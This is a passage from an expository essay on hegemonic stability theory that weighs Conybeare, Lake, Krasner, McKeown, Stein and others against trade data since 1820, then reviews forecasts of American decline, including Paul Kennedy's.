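John Conybeare attacked the other assumption in 1984, arguing that free trade is not a public good, because one country can easily exclude another from it. A government can set a low tariff on goods from one country and a high tariff on the same goods from another. Some codes from the Tokyo Round, the trade negotiations of the 1970s, gave benefits only to the states that signed them.

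Free riding is possible only if nobody can exclude the free rider. A government that controls access to its market can demand access to other markets in return, and two countries can make that exchange without a hegemon.

Conybeare also questioned whether a hegemon would want free trade. In standard trade theory, a small country loses by taxing imports, but a country that buys a large part of the world's supply can gain, because its tariff pushes down the price foreign sellers receive. Economists call the tariff with the largest net gain the optimal tariff.

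Suppose a large country imports 100 units of a good at a price of 10 and then imposes a tariff of 2 per unit. Its buyers want less, and foreign sellers who cannot easily find other customers cut their price to 9. Buyers now pay 11 and import 90 units. They lose about 95 through higher prices and forgone purchases, but the government collects 180, so the country as a whole gains 85. Foreign sellers lose 95, and the world loses 10. If a small country did the same, foreign sellers would keep their price at 10 because they could sell elsewhere, and its buyers would bear the whole tariff.

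The country with the most to gain from a tariff is thus the hegemon, which is supposed to be the champion of free trade. Defenders of the theory have several answers:

- *Retaliation.* Other countries can impose tariffs of their own. Lake pointed out that a hegemon's gain depends on the size of its trading partners as well as its own. It would gain most if it faced only small, poorly organised countries, but in the past century or so there have always been several middle-sized ones able to hit back.
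- *Lost exports.* Countries that sell less to the hegemon earn less and so buy less from it. Lake thought that over time this could outweigh the gain from cheaper imports.
- *Substitution.* In the long run foreign sellers find other customers, and a country that pays too little for its imports may find fewer people willing to supply them. Conybeare replied that anyone who relies on such long-run adjustments is merely saying that the hegemon is not really a hegemon. Gowa found this unpersuasive. She compared a hegemon to a dominant firm that forgoes some profit today to keep competitors out.
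- *The size of the gain.* Gowa reported several estimates for nineteenth-century Britain. The economic historian McCloskey estimated that by choosing free trade over an optimal tariff, Britain gave up at most 4 per cent of its national income. Douglas Irwin put the loss at about 0.5 per cent in the very short run and much less later. He found that Britain came out ahead if its example led other countries to cut their own tariffs.

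The British estimates are the best answer, since they suggest that a hegemon gives up little by keeping its market open and could easily do so for political reasons. But Irwin's finding of a net gain holds only if other countries followed Britain's example. These answers explain why a hegemon might choose free trade, but none shows that free trade is a public good or explains why other states could not arrange it among themselves.

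Lake agreed with Conybeare that free trade is not a public good, but argued that the conditions that make trade possible are close to being public goods. Traders need a currency that foreigners will accept, safe passage for their goods, credit, and reasonably steady prices and exchange rates. States can exclude others from some of these benefits. A dominant navy can ignore pirates who attack only one country's ships, and the International Monetary Fund generally excluded the Soviet bloc. Excluding a country from the benefits of a stable world economy is much harder.

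### Lending in a crisis

Kindleberger's case depends less on free trade than on what happens in a crisis. If a loan stops a banking panic in one country, banks elsewhere are safer too, whether or not their governments contributed. That protection fits the definition of a public good far better than a low tariff does. Conybeare's objection therefore applies mainly to accounts of hegemony about tariffs, and only partly to Kindleberger's.

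Keeping a market open in a slump is a less clear case. A country that keeps buying foreign goods supports incomes abroad, and some of that spending reaches countries that gave nothing in return. But the buying country can still choose whose goods to admit.

Crises also make Snidal's bargain harder to arrange. Governments can spend years negotiating over tariffs, but a panic can spread within days, before a group of states has agreed on how much each will lend. Kindleberger feared that when two or three states share responsibility, each will pass it to the others.

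This is a good argument for deciding in advance who will act, but not necessarily for having one dominant state. A group could agree on shares and procedures while markets are calm. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposed that a few great powers can act together as a "group hegemon" in global crises. They need enough combined power and an institutional arrangement that makes them use it jointly. The arrangement still has to work during a crisis, when members may be short of money or face voters who object to rescuing foreign banks.

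### Leading, coercing and exploiting

The theory is also unclear about what a hegemon does. Snidal found two versions in the literature, one with a benevolent hegemon and one with a coercive hegemon. Krasner's account includes both, since his hegemon can "entice or compel" other states to accept an open economy. A hegemon has to give something up to entice other states, but it can shift that burden onto them by compelling them. A hegemon strong enough to compel others could also exploit them by taking more than its services are worth.

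The loan fund shows how different these are. As before, the fund costs 10 and is worth 12 to the large state and 3 to each of the three small states.

| What the large state does | Each small state pays | Large state's net gain | Each small state's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads by paying for everything | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Coerces the others into sharing the cost | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Exploits the others by overcharging | 4 | 14 | –1 |

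Every row has one dominant state, a fund and a total gain of 11. A historian who observed only that a strong state and a stable economy went together could not tell which row applied. Yet the small states should regret the hegemon's decline in the first row and welcome it in the last.

The choice between the versions also affects how one should measure hegemony. A benevolent hegemon has to be large enough to gain more than the good costs, so one should measure its share of the world economy. A coercive hegemon can make others pay, so even a state that gained only 8 could keep the fund going. One would have to measure a coercive hegemon's military power and its ability to shut others out of its market. A scholar who can switch between the two versions will find a hegemon in many more periods.

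*Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* treats benevolent and coercive leadership as different forms of hierarchical rule, which dominant states generally exercise through international institutions. The two are hard to separate in practice because the same institution can lend money generously and attach harsh conditions. A single act can also be ambiguous, such as France's signing of a free-trade treaty with Britain in 1860. Napoleon III needed British support for his policy in Italy at the time, so either a British reward or British pressure could explain the treaty.

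### Lake's two leaders

Lake tried to improve hegemonic stability theory in the 1980s rather than reject it. He thought earlier scholars had focused so much on hegemons that they treated all periods without one as alike. He classified countries by their share of world trade and their labour productivity relative to other major traders. A highly productive country was a hegemon if it had more than 15 per cent of world trade and an "opportunist" if it had between 5 and 15 per cent.

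An opportunist wants foreign markets open to its exports, but it also wants to protect some industries at home, especially those in which costs fall as output grows. Two opportunists therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by protecting its market whatever the other does, but both do worse if both protect than if both stay open. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with country A's ranking first.

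| | B keeps its market open | B protects its market |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its market open | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A protects its market | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If two opportunists set trade policy only once, both would protect their industries. But they set it repeatedly, and each can punish the other later, so they can keep each other's tariffs down. A single opportunist has no equal to restrain it. In Lake's theory, a world with two leading traders can therefore be more open than a world with one, unless that one is a true hegemon.

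Lake also denied that a hegemon guarantees open trade. A hegemon has to pay for the monetary system and the other foundations of trade, and it has to persuade or force less willing countries to open their markets. If this costs more than it gains, it will stop trying. Two leaders have the same costs and must also negotiate with each other, but they may have more resources. Britain had 24.0 per cent of world trade in 1870, near the height of its power, whereas Britain and the United States together had 27.2 per cent in 1929.

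That comparison also shows the weakness of adding shares together. Britain and the United States had a larger combined share of trade in 1929 than Britain alone had in 1870, yet the United States raised its tariffs steeply in June 1930, two years before the end of what Lake counted as a period of two leaders. His theory allows for this, since he expected cooperation to fail when prices and exchange rates were unstable or when one leader seemed about to drop out, because future gains then count for less. The explanation is plausible, but he did not specify how much instability would make cooperation fail, so it is hard to say what result would have contradicted him.

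Lake's categories are also sensitive to the cut-off. He classified the United States as an opportunist in 1929, when it had 13.9 per cent of world trade, and as a hegemon in 1960, when it had 15.3 per cent. He acknowledged that the gap was small and that classifying countries still required judgement. He pointed out that the positions of other countries mattered too, since the American share was barely larger than Britain's in 1929 but about 1.6 times as large in 1960.

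*Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) models a world in which the leading country decides whether trade runs on power or on rules, and in which the lead changes hands over time. In the model, only a hegemon can create an open trading order by moving trade from power to rules, but later, weaker leaders may maintain it because they expect to lose the lead one day and would then want the rules to protect them. They do so only if countries are patient and the rules are not too costly to establish. The lead must also change hands often, because a leader that expected to stay ahead indefinitely would have little reason to bind itself.

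## Hegemony and open trade since 1820

Bargaining models show that states could open their markets to one another with or without a hegemon, but only historical evidence can establish what they did. Governments have published tariffs and trade figures since the early nineteenth century, so trade offers the most direct test of hegemonic stability theory.

### Krasner's six periods

Krasner tested the theory in the same article in which he proposed his version of it. He needed a measure of openness, and tariffs alone would have misled him. A low tariff can stop trade altogether if producers in two countries have nearly the same costs, and a government can also keep goods out with quotas or an undervalued currency. He therefore used three measures:

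- *Tariff levels.* Falling tariffs indicate growing openness.
- *Trade proportions.* These are countries' trade relative to their national income. If they rise in most countries, the world economy is opening.
- *Regional concentration.* An index compares the trade between two partners, such as France and French West Africa, with what one would expect from their shares of world trade. Zero means exactly the expected amount, and a higher number means a tighter bloc. He had figures for only four such pairs, starting in 1890.

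He measured power by comparing the leading state with the next-ranked state on income per head, total output, and shares of world trade and foreign investment.

| Period | Leading state | Trade | Krasner's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–79 | Britain, rising | Tariffs fell and trade proportions rose | Fits |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, starting to decline | Tariffs rose and trade proportions fell slightly | Fits |
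| 1900–13 | Britain, declining further | Tariffs stayed high but trade proportions rose | Does not fully fit |
| 1919–39 | United States, ahead but mostly passive | Tariffs rose, trade proportions fell and trade became more regional | Does not fully fit |
| 1945–60 | United States, dominant | Tariffs fell and trade recovered from its interwar low | Fits |
| 1960 to mid-1970s | United States, declining | Tariffs fell further and trade proportions rose | Does not fully fit |

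Krasner thought the evidence confirmed his argument "fairly well, but not perfectly", but Keohane (1997), in *Problematic Lucidity*, pointed out that only three of the six periods supported it. Random guessing between two outcomes would also be right for three of six periods on average.

Two of the three successes are also doubtful. Austria-Hungary raised its tariffs in 1876 and 1878, Italy in 1878 and Germany in 1879. Krasner put the peak of British power at about 1880, so the closure began before the decline that was supposed to explain it. Britain's trade was 2.2 times that of the next-largest trading country in both 1880 and 1890. By 1913 the ratio had fallen to 1.2, but by then trade was again growing faster than output.

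Krasner's own account of what triggered the tariffs has little to do with British power. New railways carried cheap grain from the American Midwest to the coast, and Germany, France, Russia and Italy protected their farmers against it. Britain let its farming decline, and Denmark switched from growing grain to raising animals. Krasner wrote that Britain lacked the strength to prevent the new tariffs. But if Britain could not prevent them at the height of its power, its later decline can hardly explain them.

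The years 1945–60 fit well on tariffs, but less well on the other two measures. Regional concentration was higher in 1954 than in 1938 for all four of Krasner's pairs. Webb and Krasner later published figures showing that between 1952 and 1960 trade fell relative to output in the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Canada, and rose only in West Germany and Italy. High commodity prices had inflated the figures for the early 1950s, so the fall may be misleading. Even so, most of the post-war rise in trade proportions came after 1960, when by Krasner's dates the United States was already in decline.

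The long British period from 1820 to 1879 remains the theory's clearest success, but the United States is a large exception. Its economy was 1.4 times the size of Britain's by 1860, and it kept high tariffs for the rest of the century. Krasner replied that a hegemon opens trade only where it can exert influence. The restriction is sensible, but he did not say how to identify the hegemon's area of influence except by observing which countries opened their markets.

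### Delayed reactions

Krasner offered a specific explanation for only one of the three periods that did not fit, 1900–13. In those years, he wrote, European investors lent heavily abroad, and the borrowers spent much of the money on European goods. The monetary system centred on London turned this lending into trade despite the tariffs.

After the First World War the United States led on all four of Krasner's measures, but in 1928 its share of world trade was only 26 per cent larger than Britain's. Britain's share had been about twice its nearest rival's in the late nineteenth century, so Krasner left open whether the United States was strong enough to open the world economy. He was more certain that it hardly tried. It raised tariffs in 1922 and 1930, and changed course only with the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, which let the president negotiate tariff cuts. By 1945 the United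 States had made treaties with 27 countries under the Act. These cut duties by an average of 44 per cent on 64 per cent of the goods it taxed, but the rates had been so high that the effect was limited.

The American lead shrank quickly from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. US income per head went from about twice that of the next country to 1.3 times, and the US share of world trade went from 2.2 times the next country's to 1.2 times. Yet in the 1960s the United States led the Kennedy Round, one of the largest multilateral tariff cuts of the post-war years.

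Krasner concluded that the pattern was "out of phase". Britain stayed committed to free trade long after its decline began, and the United States adopted it long after it had risen. He explained the delays by arguing that governments change policy only after a shock. Famine in the 1840s led Britain to abolish its tariffs on grain, and the Depression and a world war changed American policy. Between shocks, existing policies strengthen the groups that benefit from them. Free trade enriched British exporters and the banks of the City of London while it shrank the farming sector, which would have lobbied for protection. In the United States, a century of protection had left many industries dependent on tariffs, and congressional committees gave nearly all of them a hearing.

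The delays that this explanation requires vary greatly:

| Change in power | Change in the leading state's policy | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Britain begins to decline, about 1880 | Britain abandons free trade, 1931–32 | About 50 years |
| United States takes the lead, about 1919 | It begins to negotiate lower tariffs, 1934, and joins the first multilateral round, 1947 | 15 to 28 years |
| United States begins to decline, about 1960 | No general return to protection by 1989 | At least 29 years |

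Historians can check Krasner's account of the City and of Congress, and it makes sense of both countries' behaviour. But it attributes much of that behaviour to domestic politics. If interest groups can hold a state to the wrong policy for half a century, anyone predicting what it will do in the next decade should study those groups rather than its share of world output.

### What Britain did for free trade

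Krasner's delays concern when a hegemon starts or stops acting. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, asked whether Britain had acted as the theory requires even at its height, and concluded that it generally had not. He also complained that nobody had explained how a hegemon is supposed to create and maintain an open order, which makes it hard to know what evidence to look for.

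Britain mostly cut its own tariffs without demanding anything in return, though it might reasonably be expected to have rewarded governments that cut tariffs and punished those that raised them. It did use force or the threat of it against weaker countries. Its tariff cuts left it with few concessions to offer, and when Germany and its neighbours raised their tariffs after 1876, Britain gave up a means of retaliation by keeping its market open to them. *Before Hegemony*, an article by Lacher and Germann (2012), lists several later works that make the same complaint, that the theory does not show how British economic weight produced an open order among states.

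McKeown proposed a "political business cycle" instead. In a slump, firms face falling prices and idle capacity, so they demand protection, and governments find it hard to refuse. In a boom, the demand weakens and tariffs can come down. This explains the tariffs of the late 1870s, which followed several years of falling prices, without reference to British decline. It also fits the low tariffs of the prosperous 1860s and the high ones of the 1930s. It fits 1900–13 less well, because growth was healthy but tariffs stayed high.

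How well the business cycle explains the late nineteenth century depends on which growth figures one uses. Stein (1984), in *The hegemon's dilemma*, cited Paul Bairoch's estimates that European output grew by 2 per cent a year from the early 1840s to the late 1860s, by only 1 per cent until about 1890, and by 2.4 per cent from then until 1913. Stein also cited Angus Maddison's figures, which show no such slump, with growth of 2.2 per cent a year from 1870 to 1890 and 2.1 per cent afterwards. Stein further objected that McKeown could explain why a hegemon's open order closes in bad times but not why or how a hegemon pursues openness in good times.

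### What the hegemons conceded

Stein thought scholars had misunderstood what an open order was. In his view, no single state, however powerful, creates one. Major trading states open their markets through tariff bargains, so a hegemon needs followers and has to make concessions to get them.

Krasner wrote that the 1860 treaty between Britain and France "virtually eliminated trade barriers". Britain did abolish its duties on most French goods, and it gave the same terms to every other country. But France replaced its bans on many British goods with duties of up to 30 per cent. Britain had more success with weak states, such as Turkey in 1838 and China in 1842. It could not impose free trade even on all its own colonies, some of which introduced protective tariffs when it lifted its restrictions on their trade.

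The United States made similar concessions after 1945. It wanted to end imperial preference, under which Britain and other members of its empire charged lower tariffs on one another's goods. Krasner wrote that it used its economic leverage to force the change, but Stein described a compromise in which existing preferences survived, including American ones for Cuba and the Philippines. Western European governments openly discriminated against American goods until 1958, while they were short of dollars. Washington seldom retaliated, even when its partners broke these lopsided agreements.

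Stein's account partly supports the theory, because it shows both hegemons making sacrifices for openness, as a benevolent leader would. But it also shows that neither could obtain openness by its own decision. They got "freer trade not free trade", within a group of countries that had signed agreements. Since these agreements shut others out, Stein denied that they were a public good, though he conceded in a note that the growth they stimulated might spill over to countries outside the group.

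His reading also changes Krasner's dates. The open order of the 1860s was a network of treaties in which each country promised its partners the lowest tariff it gave anyone. If this network collapsed after 1879, its members should have raised barriers against one another, but the new farm duties fell mostly on imports from countries outside it, above all the United States. France's protectionist tariff of 1892 had a higher and a lower scale, but only Portugal paid the higher rates throughout the tariff's life. Other countries paid them only for short periods during negotiations.

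If Stein is right, trade stayed fairly open between 1880 and 1900 even though Britain, the hegemon, was declining. One of the three periods that Krasner counted as successes for his theory then counts against it. There was still some closure, however. Trade proportions fell slightly in most countries, and farmers and grain merchants whose governments had signed no treaty lost their markets.

Stein argued that only a complete political break, such as a war, can destroy an open order, and that a hegemon's decline cannot do so alone. The First World War fits this claim well. The peacetime tariff increases of 1930–32 look like a counterexample, unless the treaty network of the 1860s had never recovered from the war.

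### American decline without closure

In 1989 Krasner and Michael Webb reexamined the years after 1960, the case that had troubled Krasner in 1976. They collected figures on American power and the openness of the world economy.

| American position | Around 1950 | Around 1970 | Mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of OECD output | 57.7% (1953) | 40.4% | 39.8% (1986) |
| Output relative to the Soviet Union | 3.2 times (1951) | 1.8 times | 1.9 times (1984) |
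| Output relative to Japan | 17 times (1953) | 3.5 times | 2.8 times (1986) |
| Share of world trade | 16.6% (1948) | 12.9% | 14.0% (1986) |
| Share of world monetary reserves | 50.1% (1950) | 15.5% | 14.0% (1986) |

The trade figures in this table are half those Webb and Krasner printed. They added each country's percentage of world exports to its percentage of world imports, so their shares for all countries add up to 200.

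The American position weakened sharply until the early 1970s and then changed little on most of these measures, though it kept declining in some narrower fields. The United States became a net debtor, faced a challenge from Japan in high technology, and lost its spare capacity to produce oil. Arab exporters' oil embargo failed after the 1967 war but succeeded after the 1973 war, because by then the United States was a net oil importer and could not make up the shortfall.

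If openness depended on American power, the rapid decline before 1970 should have slowed the growth of trade. Webb and Krasner compared the volume of world trade in goods with the volume of world output of goods:

| Average yearly growth | 1949–53 | 1954–59 | 1960–69 | 1970–79 | 1980–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World trade | 5.9% | 6.3% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| World output | 4.9% | 5.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
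| Trade growth divided by output growth | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.38 |

Trade grew 1.45 times as fast as output in the 1960s and still 1.38 times as fast in 1980–87. The ratio was lowest when American dominance was greatest. Trade growth also depends on transport costs and what countries produce, so the ratio does not measure policy directly. But these figures are no evidence that the world economy was closing.

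Trade within the kind of regional bloc Krasner described also became less important on the whole. Between 1963 and 1986, Latin America's share of North American trade fell from 15.6 to 9.6 per cent, and Africa's share of the trade of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, fell from 7.0 to 3.9 per cent. Japan's trade with poorer Asian countries stayed at about a fifth of its total. But trade among EEC members grew from 23.5 to 29.3 per cent of their total, which may reflect either the removal of barriers inside the Community or a preference for fellow members.

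Finance opened even faster. Net international bank lending rose from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985. It grew 25.8 per cent a year while world output grew 10.4 per cent, both before allowing for inflation. Governments took the hardest steps towards removing capital controls in the 1970s and 1980s, after the United States had lost much of its lead. Robert Gilpin, another founder of the theory, acknowledged that this was a problem for it.

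Non-tariff barriers, such as quotas and agreements to limit exports, are the main evidence on the other side. The OECD estimated that such restrictions covered 6 per cent of manufactured imports in the United States and 11 per cent in the EEC in 1980, rising to 13 and 15 per cent by 1983. Nobody had comparable figures for earlier decades, so Webb and Krasner could not tell whether overall protection was higher in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The increase fits McKeown's business-cycle explanation quite well, since those three years included a severe recession. But that explanation does not account for why governments kept tariffs low during a decade and a half of slower growth and higher unemployment.

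Webb and Krasner concluded that if the theory means stability is possible only with a hegemon, and if the United States was no longer one, then "the world economy has performed too well, and remained too open". Krasner, one of the theory's founders, had never made that strong claim himself, but he had expected American decline to close the world economy.

The article also listed ways to defend the theory:

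- *The United States was still a hegemon.* Its economy remained by far the largest, and larger relative to its rivals than Britain's had ever been. Growing instability without collapse is roughly what one would expect from a hegemon in gradual decline.
- *The effects were delayed.* Webb and Krasner accepted that delays were likely but admitted that "no systematic analysis of lags" existed.
- *Kindleberger's version had not faced a real test.* He cared most about crises, and in the debt crisis of the early 1980s the United States still kept its market open and lent to countries that could not pay.
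- *Alliances explained openness.* The most open trade was among countries that the United States protected against the Soviet Union. They had little reason to fear one another's growth, whereas Washington restricted trade with the Soviet bloc even at a cost to American exporters.

Unlike the other versions, the alliance argument explains why the United States tolerated Japanese and European gains at its own expense. It also implies that openness among the allies should have come under strain once the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Instead, world trade expanded in the 1990s and came to include many former enemies. A defender of hegemonic stability theory can argue that the Soviet collapse left the United States more dominant than before, which should have opened trade further. On this point, the hegemonic explanation fits the 1990s better than the alliance argument does.

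### Concentrated power and world trade

Researchers can also avoid deciding which states were hegemons by measuring how unequally power was distributed among the leading states. In *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade*, Mansfield (1992) compared this concentration of power with the level of world trade and found a U-shaped relation. Trade was high when power was either very concentrated or widely spread, and low when concentration was moderate.

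A possible explanation is the optimal tariff, which lets a large buyer push down the price of its imports. When power is widely spread, few countries are large enough to gain from such a tariff, but at moderate concentration several are. At high concentration, the single dominant state may give up the gain for political reasons or to encourage others to open their markets.

This result counts against the simple claim that more concentration means more trade. But Keohane, crediting Marc Busch for the point, noted that it agrees better with Krasner's original theory. Krasner expected openness in a world with one very large state or many small ones, and closure in a world with a few large ones.

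But the agreement is weaker than it appears. The world since 1820 has never consisted only of small, highly developed states. When power was widely spread, it was spread among several great powers, and Krasner's theory predicts that such a world will be fairly closed. A short history can also easily produce a U-shaped curve. World trade rose until 1913, collapsed between the wars and recovered after 1945, while the distribution of power took only a few forms. The yearly figures change slowly, so they contain far fewer independent observations than there are years.

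### Treaties since 1800

In the largest recent study, *Hegemonic Globalization*, Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) model a world in which trade is cheaper between countries with similar laws, standards and institutions. Countries prefer different policies, but trade with a very large economy makes it worthwhile to adopt policies close to that economy's. Each country that does so gives the others another reason to follow. A hegemon can thus open the world economy through its size alone, without threatening or paying other countries.

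This offers an answer to McKeown, because Britain's inaction no longer counts against the theory. It also implies that some countries lose, since those whose preferences are far from the hegemon's may join only because everyone else has. The rise of a second hegemon can have different results. The rising country may follow the existing rules while it is small and abandon them once it is large enough for others to follow it.

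To test the model, Broner and colleagues collected 76,849 international treaties signed between 1800 and 2020 and used them as a sign that countries were aligning their policies. They used two definitions of a hegemon. The first included any country that scored above 10 on an index of national power from 0 to 100, so there could be several hegemons at once. The second included only Britain until 1919 and the United States from 1940. A hegemon's share of all new treaties was 5.3 percentage points higher under the first definition and 7.6 points higher under the second. These differences are large, because even the biggest powers sign only 10 to 25 per cent of the world's treaties in a decade.

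Countries that signed more treaties with each other also traded more. The researchers compared a country with 26 recent American treaties, such as Ethiopia, with one that had 47, such as Belgium, and put the difference in trade with the United States at 21 per cent. Their estimate relates percentage changes in treaties to percentage changes in trade, and applying it exactly gives about 16 per cent. When they compared each pair of countries only with itself at other dates, which removes fixed differences such as distance and language, the implied difference fell to about 6 per cent.

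Non-economic treaties were also associated with more trade. This suggests that treaties partly reflect generally good relations, which could promote both treaties and trade. The researchers found no significant link between future treaties and present trade, but still warned against treating the results as causal.

More importantly, these results do not show that the world as a whole is more open when there is a hegemon, because comparing treaty shares removes everything that all countries had in common in a given decade, including the general level of openness. The comparison shows that powerful countries sign more treaties than weak ones in the same decade. This supports one step in the theory, the hegemon's role in bringing countries together, but Krasner asked about differences between periods.

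The global figures are mixed. Treaty-making collapsed during both world wars and fell sharply after 2001 as Chinese power grew. But one of its two post-war peaks came in the 1970s, just after the American share of OECD output had fallen by about a third.

### What a fair test would fix in advance

Almost any combination of power and trade can be reconciled with the theory after the event:

| What happens | How a defender can explain it |
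|---|---|
| A strong state leads and trade opens | The theory is correct |
| The leader declines and trade stays open | The effect is delayed, or the state is still a hegemon |
| A strong state emerges and trade closes | It is not yet strong enough, or old interests still control its policy |
| A large country stays closed while others open | It lies outside the hegemon's area of influence |

Each explanation may be true in a particular case, but a scholar who can choose among them after seeing the result will never have to give up the theory.

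Scholars have considerable freedom in dating hegemony. Krasner treated Britain as declining from about 1880 and the United States from about 1960. The second definition in *Hegemonic Globalization* does not separate out periods of decline and leaves only the years from 1920 to 1939 without a hegemon. With those dates, the claim that openness requires a hegemon can be tested against only one period without one, and those twenty years also included the Depression and the aftermath of a world war.

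Webb and Krasner's figures show that the verdict on the theory depends on the share of output that defines a hegemon and the delay allowed before its decline affects trade. If a hegemon must have more than half of OECD output and its decline should affect trade within ten years, the United States lost its position in the 1960s, and trade should have stopped growing faster than output by 1980. It had not, so the theory fails. If the threshold is one third of OECD output, the United States was a hegemon throughout, and the period does not test the theory because hegemony did not change. If the threshold is one half but the delay can last fifty years, as it did for Britain, nobody could have judged the case before about 2010. With no limit on the delay, a defender could count the American tariff increases of 2025 as a success for the theory, 65 years after the decline began.

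A fair test would therefore settle several points before anyone looks at the trade figures:

- *Who counts as a hegemon.* This requires a measure of power and a threshold. The choice of measure matters a great deal. On an older index that gives weight to population and steel, China overtook the United States in the 1990s, but on the index that Broner and colleagues used, it was still well behind in 2022.
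- *Whether level or direction matters.* Krasner linked openness to a rising hegemon, while other versions require only that one exists. A strong but declining state should produce open trade in one version and not necessarily in the other.
- *What counts as openness, and where.* Trade can grow faster than output while tariffs stay high, as it did after 1900. The test also has to name the countries that it covers, so that a closed one cannot drop out later.
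- *How long the delay may last.* If the length depends on a shock, the researcher should say which kinds of shock qualify. Krasner did give examples for the United States, including worldwide deflation and the hostile use of oil money, but not a rule for recognising others.
- *Which rival explanation it has to beat.* McKeown's business cycle is an obvious candidate, and so are falling transport costs. Cheap railway transport both increased trade in grain and provoked tariffs against it, without any change in who led the world economy.

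Even with these rules, a test of whole periods would have only about six cases since 1820, and another might not come for decades. Individual tariff agreements are far more numerous, and for each one historians can ask whether the hegemon started the talks, what it offered or threatened, and whether the other government would have cut its tariffs anyway.

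## Forecasts of American decline and what happened

Forecasts test a theory more strictly than past cases do, because forecasters must commit themselves before they know the result. In the 1970s Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all judged that American dominance was ending or had ended. Politicians, journalists and bankers with no theory of hegemony have often said the same. This recurrent belief that a leading state is losing its position is called declinism.

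### The record since 1957

The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1988), in *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?*, wrote that the United States had just reached the peak of its fifth wave of declinism since the 1950s. Aaron Friedberg, another political scientist, summarised the first four in The American Interest in 2009:

- *Late 1950s.* Americans feared that the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, would overtake them in space and in output.
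- *Late 1960s.* The Vietnam War seemed to limit what the United States could do, just as western Europe and East Asia were growing stronger.
- *1973–74.* The Arab oil embargo seemed to begin an era of slow growth and high inflation.
- *End of the 1970s.* The Iranian revolution set off a second oil shock, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

The fifth wave came with the budget and trade deficits of the 1980s, the stock market crash of October 1987 and the success of Japanese industry.

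Most declinists specified neither a date nor a measure of decline. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, Henry Kissinger concluded that the United States had "passed its high point like so many other civilizations", a claim that no statistic could confirm or refute. The table lists forecasts specific enough to check. They come from the Hoover article, from Friedberg, from a 2012 defence of American power by Robert Kagan of the Brookings Institution, and from Phenomenal World's *Histories of Decline* (2026).

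| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gaither Commission, 1957 | By 1959 the Soviet Union could hit the United States with 100 intercontinental missiles | It had a handful at most |
| New York Times, 1950s | Soviet industrial output would exceed American output by 2000 | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 |
| CIA, 1950s | The Soviet economy would be three times the size of the American one by 2000 | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 |
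| Kindleberger, 1970s | "The dollar is finished as international money" | The dollar is still the leading reserve currency |
| Various writers around 1990 | The United States would sink to second-class economic status in the 1990s | It grew faster than Japan and most of Europe |
| Goldman Sachs, 2003 | China's total output would overtake America's around 2040 | Not yet due |
| National Intelligence Council, 2004 | The United States would still be the most powerful country in 2020 | It was |
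| National Intelligence Council, 2008 | By 2025 the United States would have less power, in a world of several major powers | China had gained a lot, but no third country was close |
| Goldman Sachs, 2009 | China's total output would overtake America's in 2027 | In 2026 it is about two thirds of America's at market exchange rates |

Most forecasts of American decline whose dates have passed were wrong, some by a wide margin. The best was the 2008 forecast by the National Intelligence Council, which advises the heads of the American intelligence agencies, but it was also among the vaguest.

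Some forecasters were not trying to be accurate. In the late 1950s, some experts said the Soviet Union had thousands of intercontinental missiles. According to Phenomenal World, this was about a hundred times the CIA's estimate, which was itself too high. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. As president, he came to suspect that he and others had "distorted the facts and created a myth".

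### Paul Kennedy and overstretch

The best-known forecast of the fifth wave came from the historian Paul Kennedy, whose book *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* appeared weeks after the crash of 1987. He compared leading states from Habsburg Spain onwards and found a common pattern. A state takes on commitments abroad while it is much richer than its rivals. Growth then shifts to other countries, but the commitments remain. Paying for them leaves less money to invest, which slows growth further and makes the commitments harder to afford. Kennedy called this "imperial overstretch". Reason's *Past Our Prime?* (1988) quoted his warning about the "awkward and enduring fact" that American obligations had outgrown American means.

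Only 38 of the nearly 700 pages in Kennedy's book dealt with the prospects of the United States, and he added them at his publisher's request. Porter (2015) reread them in *Was Paul Kennedy Right?* and found them milder than their reputation. Kennedy expected a gradual relative decline, not a collapse. He thought the Soviet Union's problems were probably much greater than America's and predicted that the United States would long remain "a very significant power in a multipolar world".

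Porter noted that Kennedy did not foresee how fast the Soviet Union would collapse, that Japan would stagnate or that the American economy would boom in the 1990s. But economic weight did shift towards Asia, and new missiles have made it harder for American forces to operate near China's coast. Porter concluded that Kennedy was "wrong on many things, but right on the main point".

This verdict is generous, because a forecast of gradual decline that gives no date or size is hard to prove wrong, especially for a country that had produced nearly half of the world's output after the Second World War. By Kagan's figures, the American share fell to about a quarter by the early 1970s and was still about a quarter in 2012. The largest fall therefore came before Kennedy's book, and the share fell little or not at all in the 25 years after it.

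The evidence on Kennedy's mechanism is mixed. The United States spent about 10 per cent of its output on defence in the mid-1950s, 7 per cent in the late 1980s and a little under 4 per cent in 2012. The boom of the 1990s followed large cuts in this share, as his theory would predict. But Japan is a difficult case for the theory. It spent only about 1 per cent of its output on defence, and in the 1980s Goldstein thought the savings might account for much of its faster growth. Japan continued to spend about 1 per cent after 1990, yet its growth collapsed.

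Huntington thought Kennedy should have blamed consumption rather than defence spending. Consumption took up 78 per cent of American output, compared with 67 per cent in Japan, so he thought the country had far more to gain by raising its savings than by cutting its defence budget.

Kennedy later acknowledged in the New Statesman (2023) that his book might have missed its moment if it had come out three years later, when Japan was stagnating and the Soviet Union was breaking up. He still defended its central claim, that a great power's military position depends on how productive its economy is relative to others. This is the most secure part of his argument, but no one can use it to predict which country will decline or when.

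### The rise of Japan

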